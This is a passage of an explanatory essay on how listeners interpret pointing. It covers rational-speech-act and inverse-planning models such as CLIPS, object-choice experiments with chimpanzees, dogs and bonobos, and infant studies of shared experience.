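One model is based on Wumpus world, a classic AI puzzle. A monster hides in one of three squares, and a hunter who cannot see it moves among three other squares. He notices a stench 85% of the time near the monster and 15% of the time elsewhere. He has one arrow. A hit earns 100 points, a miss loses 100, and each step loses a few. A guide can see everything, but she can only choose whether to point at a stench the hunter has already smelled.

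The guide needs some way to decide whether pointing is worthwhile. Jiang and colleagues call their measure the Smithian value of information, after Adam Smith, who thought that to empathise with someone is to imagine being in their situation while keeping your own view of it. The guide proceeds like this:

1. She uses the hunter's belief to predict what he will do.
2. She uses her own belief to evaluate how that will turn out.
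3. She repeats both steps for the belief he would have after she pointed.
4. The value of pointing is the improvement from the first result to the second.

In symbols, let b_R be the receiver's belief, b_S the signaller's belief, a an action, and EU an action's expected payoff:

U(b_R, b_S) = Σ P(a | b_R) × EU(a | b_S), summed over the actions a

Value of pointing = U(b_R after pointing, b_S) − U(b_R before pointing, b_S)

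Suppose the hunter thinks there is a 60% chance that the monster is above him and a 40% chance that it is to his right, and is about to shoot upwards. The shot is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 points according to his belief. The guide knows that the monster is to his right, so the shot is worth −100 points according to hers. Pointing is worth 200 points to her if it would make him shoot right instead, and nothing if he were going to shoot right anyway.

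Pointing then enters the rational speech act model as if it were an utterance. The guide's probability of pointing rises with its value, in proportion to exp(α × value). The hunter updates his belief about where the monster is by asking where it would have to be for a helpful guide to bother pointing at this stench:

P(location | point) ∝ P(point | location) × P(location)

The bottom layer is a hunter who acts on his own observations and ignores the guide. He replaces the literal listener, so the gesture does not need a literal meaning.

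Jiang and colleagues simulated 100 games for each of three kinds of hunter at each of five step costs. One hunter ignored the guide. Another counted every pointing gesture as a second, independent smell, which is strong evidence. If the monster is initially as likely to be nearby as not, one smell raises the probability to 85% and a second to 97%. The third hunter asked why the guide had pointed, and he earned the most overall. The differences among the three were larger than chance would explain (F = 9.6, p < 0.001), and so was his lead over the hunter who counted smells twice (F = 8.9, p = 0.009). The benefit therefore came from interpreting the gesture, not merely from giving the smell more weight.

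The benefit disappeared at both the lowest and highest penalties per step, where the three hunters did not differ significantly (p = 0.85 and p = 0.80). When a step lost the hunter 1 point, he could walk around and smell everything for himself with little loss. When a step lost him 9 points, he shot in a hurry regardless of what he had smelled, so the guide had little chance to change his mind. Jiang and colleagues conclude that pointing helps only when the guide is in a position to help. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. They tested directly whether the effect of the type of hunter depended on the penalty and found no significant interaction (p = 0.41), so the smaller benefit at the extremes could be chance.

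*A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* (2025) tested a later version of the game with people. A player crosses a small map with three invisible monsters, and a helper may reveal only one. Twenty people played the helper, and the same kind of calculation predicted which monster they would choose. For example, they tended to see that warning about a monster is of little use if the player can only reach it by walking into another. When people played the one crossing the map, they scored higher with an AI helper that used the model than with one that always revealed the monster nearest the start. The experiment supports the model's account of how people decide what to point at. It doesn't test how they interpret an ambiguous gesture, because pointing in this game always meant "there is a monster here".

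### Planning for two

People often give a vague instruction while doing something that makes it clear. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant, CLIPS, that uses both the instruction and the person's actions as evidence. They tested it mainly on a grid puzzle in which a person wants one of four gems and locked doors stand in the way. Each door opens with a key of the same colour. The person makes some moves and gives one instruction, and the assistant has to help.

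CLIPS works from a model of how the person came to act and speak:

1. The person has one goal from a fixed list, and all the goals are equally likely in advance.
2. The person makes a joint plan that covers their own moves and the assistant's.
3. The person carries out their own part, usually efficiently.
4. The person picks out a few important steps of the plan and puts them into words.

It then reverses the model, as in inverse planning, but with an extra term for the words:

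P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

A language model provides the last term by scoring how likely the person's sentence is, given those steps. CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that are still possible.

In CLIPS, the joint plan substitutes for common ground. CLIPS models the person as planning for both themselves and the assistant, so it never has to compute what the person thinks the assistant thinks they want, or the endless further levels in the strict definition of common ground. CLIPS updates its beliefs only on what the person does and says. If it also treated the assistant's own behaviour as evidence about the joint plan, it might infer from the assistant's standing still that the person needed no help.

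In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key when three are available, and CLIPS picks the one the person needs to reach the yellow gem. In another, the person says "this" door while standing equally close to two, and CLIPS identifies the right one from the plan. When the person asks for one red key but needs two, CLIPS fetches both. When it cannot tell which of two gems the person wants, it unlocks the door that leads to both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also gave the puzzles to 100 people.

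| Who or what interpreted the instruction | Average probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS using words only | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| CLIPS using actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 |

A score of 1 in the first column was impossible because some of the puzzles fit several goals equally well. An assistant that took the instruction literally and carried it out as efficiently as possible chose the right help 65% of the time. In a simulated household, where a person might put three plates on the table and ask for "the forks and knives", CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63 when it used both words and actions, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. The GPT-4V result is a poor guide to current models because GPT-4V is several generations old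 and saw only the last frame of each animation.

### Replacing the list of goals

CLIPS can consider only the goals on its list, and it checks every one. Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *CEMIR vs. FISER* that earlier Bayesian methods generally depend on hand-written goals, which restricts their use with open-ended instructions. Several successors rely more on a language model.

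One of them, Tomcat, gets a few worked examples of how to reason about an instruction and then reasons in words, without calculating probabilities. In *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025), Hosseynzadeh and colleagues report that it matched human participants on a test that again involves doors, keys and gems. In one scenario the person stands by a red door and asks for "a red key for this door", but a second red door also blocks the way to the gem, so the assistant should realise that the person needs two keys.

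In *Masked IRL* (2025), a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, a person says "Stay away" and demonstrates a path for a robot. GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points, which is what the person would have demonstrated without any special concern. If the demonstration bends away from the table, GPT-5 can infer that the table is the concern and complete the instruction as "Stay away from the table."

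General knowledge of this kind can replace a designer's list of goals, but it doesn't make every request clear. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues compared two methods on 400 household episodes in which a person does several things and then makes a vague request. FISER has a language model infer the person's goal before deciding what to do. CEMIR, their own method, also gives the model descriptions and pictures that other AI models generate from the episode's text. They tested four language models, the largest of them GPT-5, at four levels of difficulty and found no significant difference between the methods in any of the 16 comparisons. This makes sense, because a picture generated from the text contains no new information about what the person wants. At the hardest level, even perfect reasoning about the episode would leave several possibilities open, and a listener would need to know the person's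 preferences to choose among them.

### What the designer supplies

In each of these models, the designers supplied the common ground. Frank and Goodman measured it and entered it as a prior. Jiang and colleagues specified that the hunter knew the guide could see everything and wanted to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built in the list of goals and the assumption that the person plans for both parties. The models show how a listener can use common ground and how much that can help, but they are not evidence that a listener has to acquire it by interacting with people.

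In the tidying example, a system could learn the 0.6 and the 0.1 from enough recordings of other families. As with the lost keys, though, it could not learn from training data which number applies this afternoon. To find out whether this adult was in the room, the system would need to have been watching or to be told, but it would not need to have done any tidying.

Some models allow common ground to be incomplete. In *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021), each partner imagines a single "We" with joint beliefs and goals, but the two partners may imagine it differently. Their actions and signals bring the two versions closer. In simulations, the model did better when the partners reasoned more deeply about each other, but it beat the alternatives even at the shallowest level. The paper credits much of this performance to shared knowledge and the logic of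 cooperation, so a listener who has plenty of common ground with a speaker may need little reasoning about what the speaker thinks. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) models how common ground builds up. It follows Clark in treating each addition as an exchange in which one person presents something and another accepts it.

The models also assume that the speaker chooses signals with the listener's reasoning in mind, and not every speaker does. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) paired language models with "Literal Lisa", a speaker whose incomplete instructions often did not mean what the context suggested. Even when feedback indicated that the contextual reading was probably wrong, Claude chose it 92.4% of the time, GPT 79% and Gemini 70%. Some people also kept to the contextual reading but became less confident, while others started to guess.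 A listener in this position needs to learn how the particular speaker uses signals. If an adult is equally likely to point at a toy whether she wants it tidied or looked at, her gesture does not change the child's initial probability of 0.5.

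## Experiments on whether apes and dogs understand pointing

The young hunter learns from the guide's gesture because he assumes she is trying to help him. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether apes and dogs make the same assumption about people. Many concluded that chimpanzees understand what others are trying to do but not that someone might point to help a chimpanzee. Later experiments have made this conclusion much less certain.

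### The object-choice task

The standard test goes like this:

1. An experimenter hides food in one of two opaque containers while the animal cannot see.
2. The experimenter points to the container with the food, usually looking at it as well.
3. The animal picks one container. If it picks the wrong one, it gets nothing.
4. The experimenter repeats this, varying the side. An animal that ignores the gesture will be right about half the time.

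Apes readily look where a person is looking, and may fetch food if they see it there. Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012) explain in *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing* that an animal can exploit someone's gaze even if that person doesn't know the animal is there. The object-choice task takes more understanding, because the gaze leads to a dull container and the animal has to work out why anyone would direct its attention there. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, describes the necessary inference as "he intends that I know where the food is", which places one mental state inside another.

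In most studies, chimpanzees choose at chance when a person points to one of several containers, although they can learn to follow pointing over many trials, especially if the finger is close to the container. Dogs do well, often from the first trial, and so do human infants soon after their first birthday. Kirchhofer and colleagues attribute dogs' skill to domestication, since puppies follow pointing from an early age and untrained wolves do poorly.

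### Asking for an object

Chimpanzees might fail the standard task because they think the person means the container itself, or because they don't expect anyone to help them find food. Kirchhofer and colleagues designed a version to rule out both explanations. Two everyday objects, such as a rope and a piece of hose, lay in plain view behind the animal, within its reach but not the experimenter's. She pointed at the one she wanted from about 2.4 metres away, looked back and forth between it and the animal, and said "Give it to me!" The animal earned a treat by handing over the right object.

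The 20 chimpanzees chose correctly in 8.15 of 16 trials on average, and none of them did significantly better than chance. The 32 dogs averaged 11.16, and nine of them individually beat chance. On the first trial, 24 of the 32 dogs chose correctly, compared with 9 of the 20 chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were willing to take part, since they handed over the object they had picked in 96% of trials. The nine chimpanzees who lived on Ngamba Island in Uganda did not do significantly better with a familiar keeper than with a stranger.

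These results fit poorly with Tomasello and Carpenter's earlier account, in which an ape follows the gesture to the right bucket but doesn't see why it matters. In this experiment there was nothing to find beyond the object itself, and the chimpanzees still chose at random. Kirchhofer and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees either didn't understand which object the experimenter meant, or understood but didn't think it important for getting food. If the second explanation is right, 16 trials of winning and losing treats didn't teach them that it was, since they did no better in the second half than in the first.

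### The shared intentionality hypothesis

Tomasello explains such failures with the shared intentionality hypothesis, which holds that humans differ from other apes mainly in their ability to coordinate attention and action with others, each knowing that the other is doing the same. Apes know what others can see and what goals they pursue, but they don't form joint goals or attend to things jointly in this strict sense.

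Some evidence for the hypothesis does not involve pointing. In an experiment Tomasello describes, a chimpanzee entered a room where a person was watching a video, and watched it too. In one condition, the person looked at the chimpanzee just as the video began, so that each could know the other was watching. In the other, the person looked only after the video was off. Children in a similar experiment later chose to be closer to the person who had looked at them at the start. The chimpanzees kept the same distance in both conditions. Distance is an indirect measure of joint attention, but the experiment comes closer than most to testing whether an ape cares about "knowing together".

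Evidence from competition is less clear. Kirchhofer and colleagues mention findings that chimpanzees use a person's gesture better when the person is a rival. The hypothesis predicts this, because an ape can act on a rival's goal without assuming that the rival wants to inform it. But *Prelinguistic human infants and great apes show different communicative strategies* cites a study in which apes failed to use pointing even in competition.

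*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* (Sauciuc and Persson, 2023) argues that the theory defines joint attention too narrowly. Researchers often look for smiles and for glances between the object and the partner as signs of joint attention, but these vary between human cultures. A study of human and chimpanzee infants, with each species raised in three different settings, found that the two species' ranges of behaviour overlapped. Sauciuc and Persson accept that apes do not match human levels of joint understanding, but they dispute that the difference is one of kind.

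Motivation could also explain the difference. Kaller (2012), in *Joint Attention in Wild Chimpanzees and Human Infants*, shone a laser spot where mothers and their offspring could see it. Human pairs from Uganda and Britain engaged in joint attention significantly more than wild chimpanzees, which did so only twice. Kaller concluded that chimpanzees have the skill but may lack the desire to use it. *Characterizing the personality and gray matter volume of chimpanzees* reports that captive chimpanzees who respond poorly to joint attention cues tend to score lower on extraversion.

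### Different tests for dogs and apes

The contrast between dogs and apes looks weaker given how researchers tested them. Clark, Elsherif and Leavens (2019), in *Ontogeny vs. Phylogeny in Primate/Canid Comparisons*, collected data on 2,534 animals from 71 studies of the object-choice task.

| Feature of the animals or tests | Dogs | Nonhuman primates |
|---|---|---|
| Close daily contact with people | 91% | 6% |
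| Barrier between animal and experimenter | Under 1% | 99% |
| Pointing from at least 40 cm away | 74% | 16% |
| Median distance between containers | 155 cm | 58 cm |

At least one of these differences should have helped the apes. Primates were usually tested with a finger close to the container, which should be easier to follow. Barriers do seem to lower scores. Kirchhofer and colleagues tested half their dogs behind one, and those dogs averaged 10.13 correct choices, compared with 12.18 for the rest. Still, the dogs behind the barrier outperformed the chimpanzees.

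That leaves upbringing, which Kirchhofer and colleagues did not match. They also selected their dogs heavily. Hopkins, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?*, note that only 32 of 73 recruited dogs completed the study, and that 27 of those were from working breeds such as retrievers and border collies. Retrievers that enjoy fetching things for people are not typical of dogs in general.

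Clark and colleagues also report that 20 primates with occasional human contact outscored 22 dogs with little or none when the experimenter pointed from a distance. However, the primates' median score was exactly at chance, so the comparison shows only that some dogs are bad at the task. Clark and colleagues say the difference between species disappears once researchers match animals' experience and testing conditions, but their data hardly allow that test because very few of the primates had experience with people comparable to a pet dog's.

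It is also unclear whether the dogs' skill comes from domestication. *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves* compared 12 wolves, 14 dogs living in packs and 12 pet dogs, and all three groups responded similarly to communicative cues. The groups were small, but this result and the poor scores of shelter dogs in other studies cast some doubt on the usual evolutionary explanation. Whether or not that explanation is right, the chimpanzees' failures still need to be explained.

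### Apes that follow pointing

Enculturated apes, which people raise much like children and often teach to communicate with signs or symbols, do better in pointing experiments than other captive apes. As Clark and colleagues recount, Call and Tomasello found a marked difference in 1994 between an enculturated orangutan and one raised in an institution. They suggested that apes, and perhaps human infants too, need early human-like interaction to understand others' intentions.

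Hopkins and colleagues argue that the success of enculturated apes should not be dismissed as mere training, because children also need a great deal of interaction before they understand pointing. If they are right, this success is evidence that the ability is not uniquely human and that it can be learned through interaction. It does not show which part of the interaction matters, because enculturated apes spend years in joint activity with people but also see many more pointing gestures and get more practice in attending to humans.

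Some chimpanzees without this upbringing also succeed. Hopkins and colleagues gave each of 35 laboratory chimpanzees a small rock and pointed to one of two pipes in the cage wall. The chimpanzees had to return the rock through that pipe. They chose the correct pipe 66% of the time in their first session of 20 trials, and 11 of them individually beat chance. Thirty chimpanzees went on to a test with three pipes, where guessing would give about 33%, and averaged 71% in the first session.

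In a much larger study using hidden food, *Neuroanatomical correlates of individual differences in the object choice task in chimpanzees*, Hopkins, Mulholland and colleagues (2022) tested 138 chimpanzees. The animals chose correctly 66.3% of the time overall, and 43% of them passed individually. Those raised by people in a nursery for their first three years did no better than the others, so ordinary hand-rearing evidently doesn't provide whatever enculturated apes gain. Most of the 138 had taken part in earlier studies of social cognition, which may have helped or hindered them.

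In the experiment with pipes, the experimenter's fingertip was only 5 to 10 cm from the end of the correct pipe. *Prelinguistic human infants and great apes show different communicative strategies* suggests that the chimpanzees may simply have used the pipe nearest the hand. Tomasello makes a similar point about nearly all the positive results and suggests that apes may see such a gesture as the start of a reach. One exception is a study in which the containers were far apart and the experimenter turned to face the correct one. Tomasello thinks the apes in that study may just have walked round to see the experimenter's face.

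Some experiments support this suspicion. *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy* describes how the psychologist Daniel Povinelli's team trained seven chimpanzees until they followed pointing almost perfectly. When the experimenter's hand was further from the food, five of them did no better than chance. The team then had the experimenter sit nearer the wrong box while pointing at the right one, and all seven chose the wrong box. When the fingertip was equally far from both boxes, they chose at random. The chimpanzees had learned to go by distance, which had led them to the right box throughout their training. Three-year-old children got the same problems right from the first trial.

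### Apes that point

Captive apes point for people, usually to request food they can't reach. In 2013, Hopkins and colleagues found it odd that chimpanzees could make such requests but not understand them. Tomasello answers that the apes are not really pointing. When chimpanzees saw food next to a person some distance away, they went as close as they could and pushed a hand through the mesh, and almost never pointed from where they were. He interprets this as a reach that has become a habit because people respond to it. He also cites an experiment by Halina and colleagues in which a person either looked at the food an ape had indicated but did nothing, or looked at the wrong object. The apes reacted the same way in both cases, as if they wanted only the food and didn't mind whether the person had understood.

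Apes seldom point for each other. Moore, Call and Tomasello (2015), in *Production and Comprehension of Gestures between Orang-Utans*, studied an exception, an orangutan called Bimbo. He could see which of two boxes held food but couldn't open them, while his partner could open them but not see inside. Bimbo pointed regularly and accurately, but his partners, five females, responded to his gestures only 19 times in 90 trials. The experiment can't show whether they didn't understand him or saw no reason to give him the food.

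Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether three bonobos consider what a partner knows. Each bonobo watched someone hide a treat under one of several cups and would receive it if a human partner found it. The partner saw the hiding place in one condition and had a screen in the way in the other, with 24 trials in each. Slashdot's *Bonobos Can Tell When They Know Something You Don't* reports that the bonobos pointed in about 20% more trials, and about 1.5 seconds sooner, when the partner didn't know where the treat was. Catherine Crockford, a primatologist who was not involved, told Michigan Public (2025) that the effect appeared in "at least two of three" bonobos.

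Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, offers a simpler explanation. During practice, the partner always saw the hiding and handed over the treat whether or not the bonobo pointed. The bonobos could have learned that pointing was unnecessary in that situation, which was almost identical to the trials with a knowledgeable partner. When the screen was up, staying still earned a treat only a third of the time, so they had a reason to point. In Tauzin's own experiments, with more participants and no such practice, apes and infants both adjusted how they pointed, but only infants did so to inform a partner who was ignorant or mistaken.

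Tauzin's explanation fits the bonobo results, but it doesn't obviously extend to the wild. Wild chimpanzees that see a dangerous snake give more alarm calls when their companions have not noticed it, and nobody rewards them for calling. Hopkins and colleagues consider this a way of informing others. The behaviour suggests that apes can track what a companion doesn't know, which is one part of shared reference, but it does not show that they expect the companion to recognise what they are doing.

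### Calling the chimpanzee's name

In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026) propose that chimpanzees usually fail to follow pointing because they are not paying attention. In their view, a chimpanzee looking for food is in a "foraging mindset" and ignores people unless they might compete for the food.

The experiment included nine chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary, four of which had taken part in Kirchhofer and colleagues' study. Each chimpanzee knew how to work with a person to get grapes out of an apparatus, which required two tools. The tools were in one of two boxes 1.5 metres apart. The chimpanzee picked up a key that it could use on only one box, because it could not get the key out again. Meanwhile, an experimenter squatted midway between the boxes and gave one of three sets of cues. For pointing, the experimenter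 stretched an arm across the body and held it there, so the hand was never close to the correct box. Each chimpanzee had 12 trials with each set of cues.

| Cues from the experimenter | Correct choices | Chimpanzees with at least 9 of 12 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing, gaze, calling the chimpanzee's name and food grunts | 73% | 6 |
| Pointing and gaze | 53% | 1 |
| Gaze and food grunts | 46% | 0 |

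The experimenter imitated food grunts, which are sounds chimpanzees make around food. The group scored significantly above chance only with the first set of cues (p = 0.016).

The sample was small, with nine animals from one sanctuary, but eight of them did better when the experimenter added the sounds to pointing. The ninth, Indi, got 11 out of 12 either way, despite having taken part in the earlier study in which no chimpanzee beat chance. The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction, because two animals, Medina and Pasa, accounted for nearly half of it. Even with all the cues, only three of the nine individually beat chance by a two-sided test, and one, Namukisa, chose correctly just four times.

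Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effects of the name and the grunts. The name may have made the chimpanzee look up, and the grunts may have made it care about what it saw. Melis and colleagues also infer that attention-grabbing sounds do not help without pointing, but the condition without pointing left out the name too. A chimpanzee that had heard its name might have watched the experimenter more closely and chosen correctly from the gaze alone.

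In a large study by Hopkins and colleagues, the experimenters always called the chimpanzee's name when they pointed. Adding grunts made no difference. The chimpanzees were right on average in 5.70 of 8 trials without grunts and 5.65 with them, so the name may be enough. But according to Melis and colleagues, the finger in that study was right next to the target, and years of testing may already have taught those chimpanzees to watch people.

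The results Melis and colleagues report are too weak to support their conclusion that chimpanzees understand cooperative communicative intentions. Keeping the hand far from the boxes rules out the trick that Povinelli's chimpanzees had learned, but the chimpanzees could still have followed a more general rule, learned over decades of living with keepers, that good things tend to lie in the direction of a person's outstretched arm. To test for that, an experimenter could call the name, make the grunts and stretch out an arm for some unrelated reason. A chimpanzee that understood the gesture as a message should then be less inclined to follow it.

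### Whether getting attention is part of shared reference

If someone shouts "Anna!" across a noisy kitchen before pointing at a smoking pan, Anna looks up and knows that the pointing is meant for her. If a saucepan lid crashed instead, she would also look up, but she would have no reason to think that anyone wanted to communicate.

If the chimpanzees needed to hear their name only because it got their attention, as any loud noise might, then they had failed earlier because they missed the signal, and those failures are little evidence about shared reference. If they needed to know that the gesture was meant for them, then the name served as an ostensive cue, and the experimenter had supplied part of what shared reference consists of. Melis and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that slightly supports the first interpretation. In that study, chimpanzees followed a person's gaze to an object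 about equally well after hearing their name and after other attention-getting signals. But the study measured only where they looked, whereas the object-choice task requires them to act on what they see. Nobody has yet repeated Melis and colleagues' experiment with a meaningless noise in place of the name.

Either way, the successful chimpanzees may not have had shared reference in the full sense. Medina could have found the tools by assuming that the experimenter was indicating a box, without considering whether the experimenter knew that she had understood. She needed the tools and had a key in her hand, so the gesture had only one sensible purpose. This suggests that a listener can benefit from pointing without mutual knowledge when the purpose is obvious. The lost keys are a harder case because that gesture had two sensible purposes.

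In this experiment, taking part in a joint task did not help chimpanzees that weren't watching. The chimpanzees knew the collaborative task equally well in all three conditions, but as a group they did no better than chance when the experimenter only pointed and looked.

### Interpreting a machine's score

These experiments don't show whether a machine needs shared reference, but they do show how easily a score on a gesture task can be misread. A vision model that picks the wrong mug may not have detected the finger in the image, or may have given more weight to the accompanying text. A robot may identify the right mug and still leave it alone because its training rewarded something else. Changing the test conditions can help distinguish these causes. For example, if a model does much better when prompted to look at the person's hand, its earlier failure was at least partly due to inattention.

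A model could score well without understanding pointing by choosing whichever object is nearest the hand, as Povinelli's chimpanzees did, if that object is usually the right one in its training images. Researchers can test for this by putting the wrong object closer to the hand.

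## Experiments on how infants use shared experience to interpret pointing

Human infants pass the object-choice task soon after their first birthday. To find out what they rely on, psychologists have kept an adult's gesture or request the same and varied what the infant did with that adult earlier. An infant who relies only on the gesture or request should respond the same way whatever that history. By 14 months infants take the history into account, although psychologists disagree about how well infants understand what the other person knows.

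### From following a gaze to finding a toy

Infants begin to look where other people are looking in the second half of their first year and do so reliably by about 12 months, according to Tomasello and Haberl (2003), in *Understanding Attention*. Over the next six months, they learn to follow a gaze past a distracting object and into the space behind them. Most infants in Western cultures start pointing at around 11 or 12 months. At about the same age, they follow an adult's pointing to distant things and look back at the adult to check that they have found the right one.

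Infants themselves already point for many purposes. In parents' notes that Tomasello and colleagues describe, infants of 11 to 14 months pointed at a window they wanted someone to open, at the door when their father was about to leave, and at an object that had hurt them earlier.

Infants seem to start using someone else's pointing to find a hidden toy slightly later. In 2005, Tanya Behne, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello tested this with an object-choice task, and infants succeeded from 14 months. In a control condition, the adult extended her finger towards the correct container while absent-mindedly examining her own wrist, and the infants did not find the toy. This makes it unlikely that infants simply go wherever a finger is directed. Melis and colleagues' experiment with chimpanzees lacked this kind of control.

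Liebal, Behne and colleagues (2009) note in *Infants use shared experience to interpret pointing gestures* that a simple explanation remains, in which the infant is already searching for the toy, the gesture draws attention to a container, and so the infant searches there. If the adult is busy inspecting her hand, it may not draw attention to the container in the same way. This explanation doesn't require infants to consider what the adult knows or why she is pointing.

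### Two adults and two games

Liebal and colleagues tested this explanation with a gesture that could mean two things. An infant did a puzzle with one adult. The last piece was missing, so the adult left, saying they would continue later. On the other side of the room, a second adult and the infant then played a tidying game in which they tossed objects into a basket. Towards the end, the second adult secretly placed an orange cardboard triangle on the floor, halfway between the two games. It could be the missing puzzle piece or one more thing to tidy away. The first adult came back, and one of the two adults called the infant's name, pointed at the triangle and said "Oh, there!"

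The referential intention was obvious, since there was only one new object to point at, but the infant had to work out the social intention. Among 24 infants aged 18 months, most put the triangle into the puzzle when the first adult pointed, and most put it into the basket when the second adult did. Neither pattern is likely to be due to chance (p < 0.02 and p < 0.04). The response to the first adult is more informative because the infants had just been tidying up, so an infant who interpreted the gesture by their own current activity would have used the basket. The adults also did not reveal the answer by how they pointed, since someone who watched the videos without knowing the condition could not tell which game any of the gestures concerned.

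The 24 infants aged 14 months often put the triangle into one of the games, but their choice did not depend on who was pointing. Liebal and colleagues suspected that two people and two new games were too much for them to remember, so in a second experiment, 30 infants of each age played only the tidying game, with one adult. Near the end, a second adult came in, who had played with the infants earlier using unrelated toys, and one of the two adults pointed at a new object. Each infant did this twice, once with each adult pointing. This setup is almost the same as the one in the tidying calculation, where pointing was a good sign of a request to tidy only if the adult had taken part.

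| Infants who put the object in the basket | 14 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| For both adults | 5 | 8 |
| Only for the adult who had shared the game | 6 | 6 |
| Only for the other adult | 0 | 0 |
| For neither adult | 19 | 16 |

If it made no difference who pointed, a split as uneven as six to none would occur only about 3% of the time. But the effect at each age comes entirely from those six infants, and over half of each group never used the basket for the new object. Liebal and colleagues attribute this to the distraction of the second adult's arrival. They also excluded 20 of the younger infants, mostly for being too fussy or not finishing both trials.

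When the second adult pointed, 67% of the 14-month-olds and 86% of the 18-month-olds did something active with the object, such as examining it, showing it to her or pointing at it themselves. Those are sensible responses to someone who seems to be saying "look at that". They also suggest that the infants weren't shy of her, since shy infants should have done little.

### Which of three toys

Other experiments use an ambiguous request to test whether infants can identify the object an adult has in mind. Tomasello and Haberl chose three objects infants were unlikely to know: a garden tool, a kitchen utensil and a pet toy. Two adults and an infant played with the first two for about a minute each. One adult then left the room while the other played with the infant and the third object. When she returned, she looked towards all three objects on a tray, exclaimed excitedly and asked the infant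 to give "it" to her. In the control condition, she stood two or three metres away and watched instead of leaving.

The 24 infants aged 18 months picked the third toy more often than chance only when the adult had missed it. They apparently understood that people get excited about new things, and that this toy was new to her but not to them. The result was less clear for the 48 infants aged 12 months, who tended to choose the third toy in both conditions, perhaps because it was the last one they had played with.

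Tomasello and Haberl therefore tested another 48 infants of that age, this time having the adult miss the first toy. The infants chose that toy more often if the adult had been away than if she had watched (p = 0.04, one-tailed), although not significantly more often than chance (p = 0.07). The best evidence comes from comparing the two experiments, because infants whose adult had missed the last toy and infants whose adult had missed the first toy made nearly opposite choices.

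In those experiments the right answer was something the adult had not seen. Moll, Richter and colleagues (2008), in *Fourteen-Month-Olds Know What "We" Have Shared in a Special Way*, reversed this, so that the right answer was something she and the infant had enjoyed together. They divided 108 infants equally among three conditions:

1. An adult and the infant came across the same toy in three different places, with great excitement each time, and then played with two other toys in a more ordinary way. The same adult later made the request.
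2. The infant had exactly the same experiences, but the request came from a different adult, who had not seen any of the toys.
3. The infant watched from 2.5 metres away as an adult found the toy three times and enjoyed it alone. That adult made the request.

Each infant was asked once, in the same ambiguous way. In the first condition, infants chose the special toy more often than the one-in-three rate expected by chance (p < 0.01). In the other two, they chose at chance. The second condition rules out that infants simply handed over whichever toy they found most exciting. The third suggests that seeing this adult get excited about the toy was not enough, and that the infants had to have shared the experience.

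Two psychologists outside this research group, Patricia Ganea and Megan Saylor, found something similar in 2007. When an adult asked 15- and 18-month-olds "Can you get it for me?", the infants handed over the object they had searched for with that adult earlier, but they did not do so when a new adult asked. Infants also use shared experience when they are the ones pointing. Liebal, Carpenter and Tomasello found in *Infants' Use of Shared Experience in Declarative Pointing* (2010) that 18-month-olds preferred to point out a picture of the kind of thing they had enjoyed with an adult, but only when pointing for that adult. The results at 14 months were mixed.

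### What a new word refers to

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Dare Baldwin tested whether infants attach a new word to the object they are looking at or to the one the speaker is looking at. While an infant looked at one unfamiliar toy, an adult looked at another toy inside a bucket and said a new word. When later asked for the named toy, infants of about 18 months chose the one the adult had been looking at.

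Baldwin's infants could solve the problem by checking the speaker's gaze, so her results do not show that they used any history with the speaker. Gaze is less helpful in an experiment that Tomasello and Haberl describe. An adult threw an object down a curved pipe and said "Now, modi". Two-year-olds assumed that the word referred to whatever was new. They took it to be the name of the object if they had just seen other objects go down the pipe, and the name of the action if they had just seen the adult do other things with the same object.

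In another experiment, two-year-olds played with four toys, one of them while their mother was out of the room. She came back, looked at all four and exclaimed, "Oh, a gazzer!" The children inferred that a gazzer was the toy that was new to her, although they themselves had played with all four for equally long.

### Rich and lean readings

On a rich reading of these results, infants represent what other people know and what they share with those people, and they point in order to change what someone knows or feels. On a lean reading, infants have learned what tends to follow certain behaviour, or rely on simple associations, without representing anyone's knowledge. For example, *Prelinguistic human infants and great apes show different communicative strategies* outlines the view that infants learn to point things out because adults reward them with attention or interesting objects.

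Some simpler explanations fail. The puzzle experiment counts against the idea that infants just carry on with what they were doing, and a preference for the most exciting toy cannot explain why the infants' choice depended on who asked. Novelty better explains Tomasello and Haberl's results. They accept that infants may know only that people prefer to explore things they have not seen, but add that infants would still have to keep track of what each person has seen. Novelty does not explain Moll and colleagues' first condition, in which the adult already knew all three toys.

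Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that infants associate the first adult with the puzzle, so her pointing brings it to mind. Liebal and colleagues reply that both adults were in the room when one of them pointed, but this is weak because infants were presumably paying most attention to the adult who had just called their name. They argue more convincingly that the infants in Moll and colleagues' third condition could also associate the adult with the toy, yet did not choose it. But watching someone from 2.5 metres away may create a weaker association than playing with her, and those infants had already played with all three toys with somebody else. To separate the two explanations properly, researchers would need to make sure that infants remembered the adult's connection with the toy equally well in both cases.

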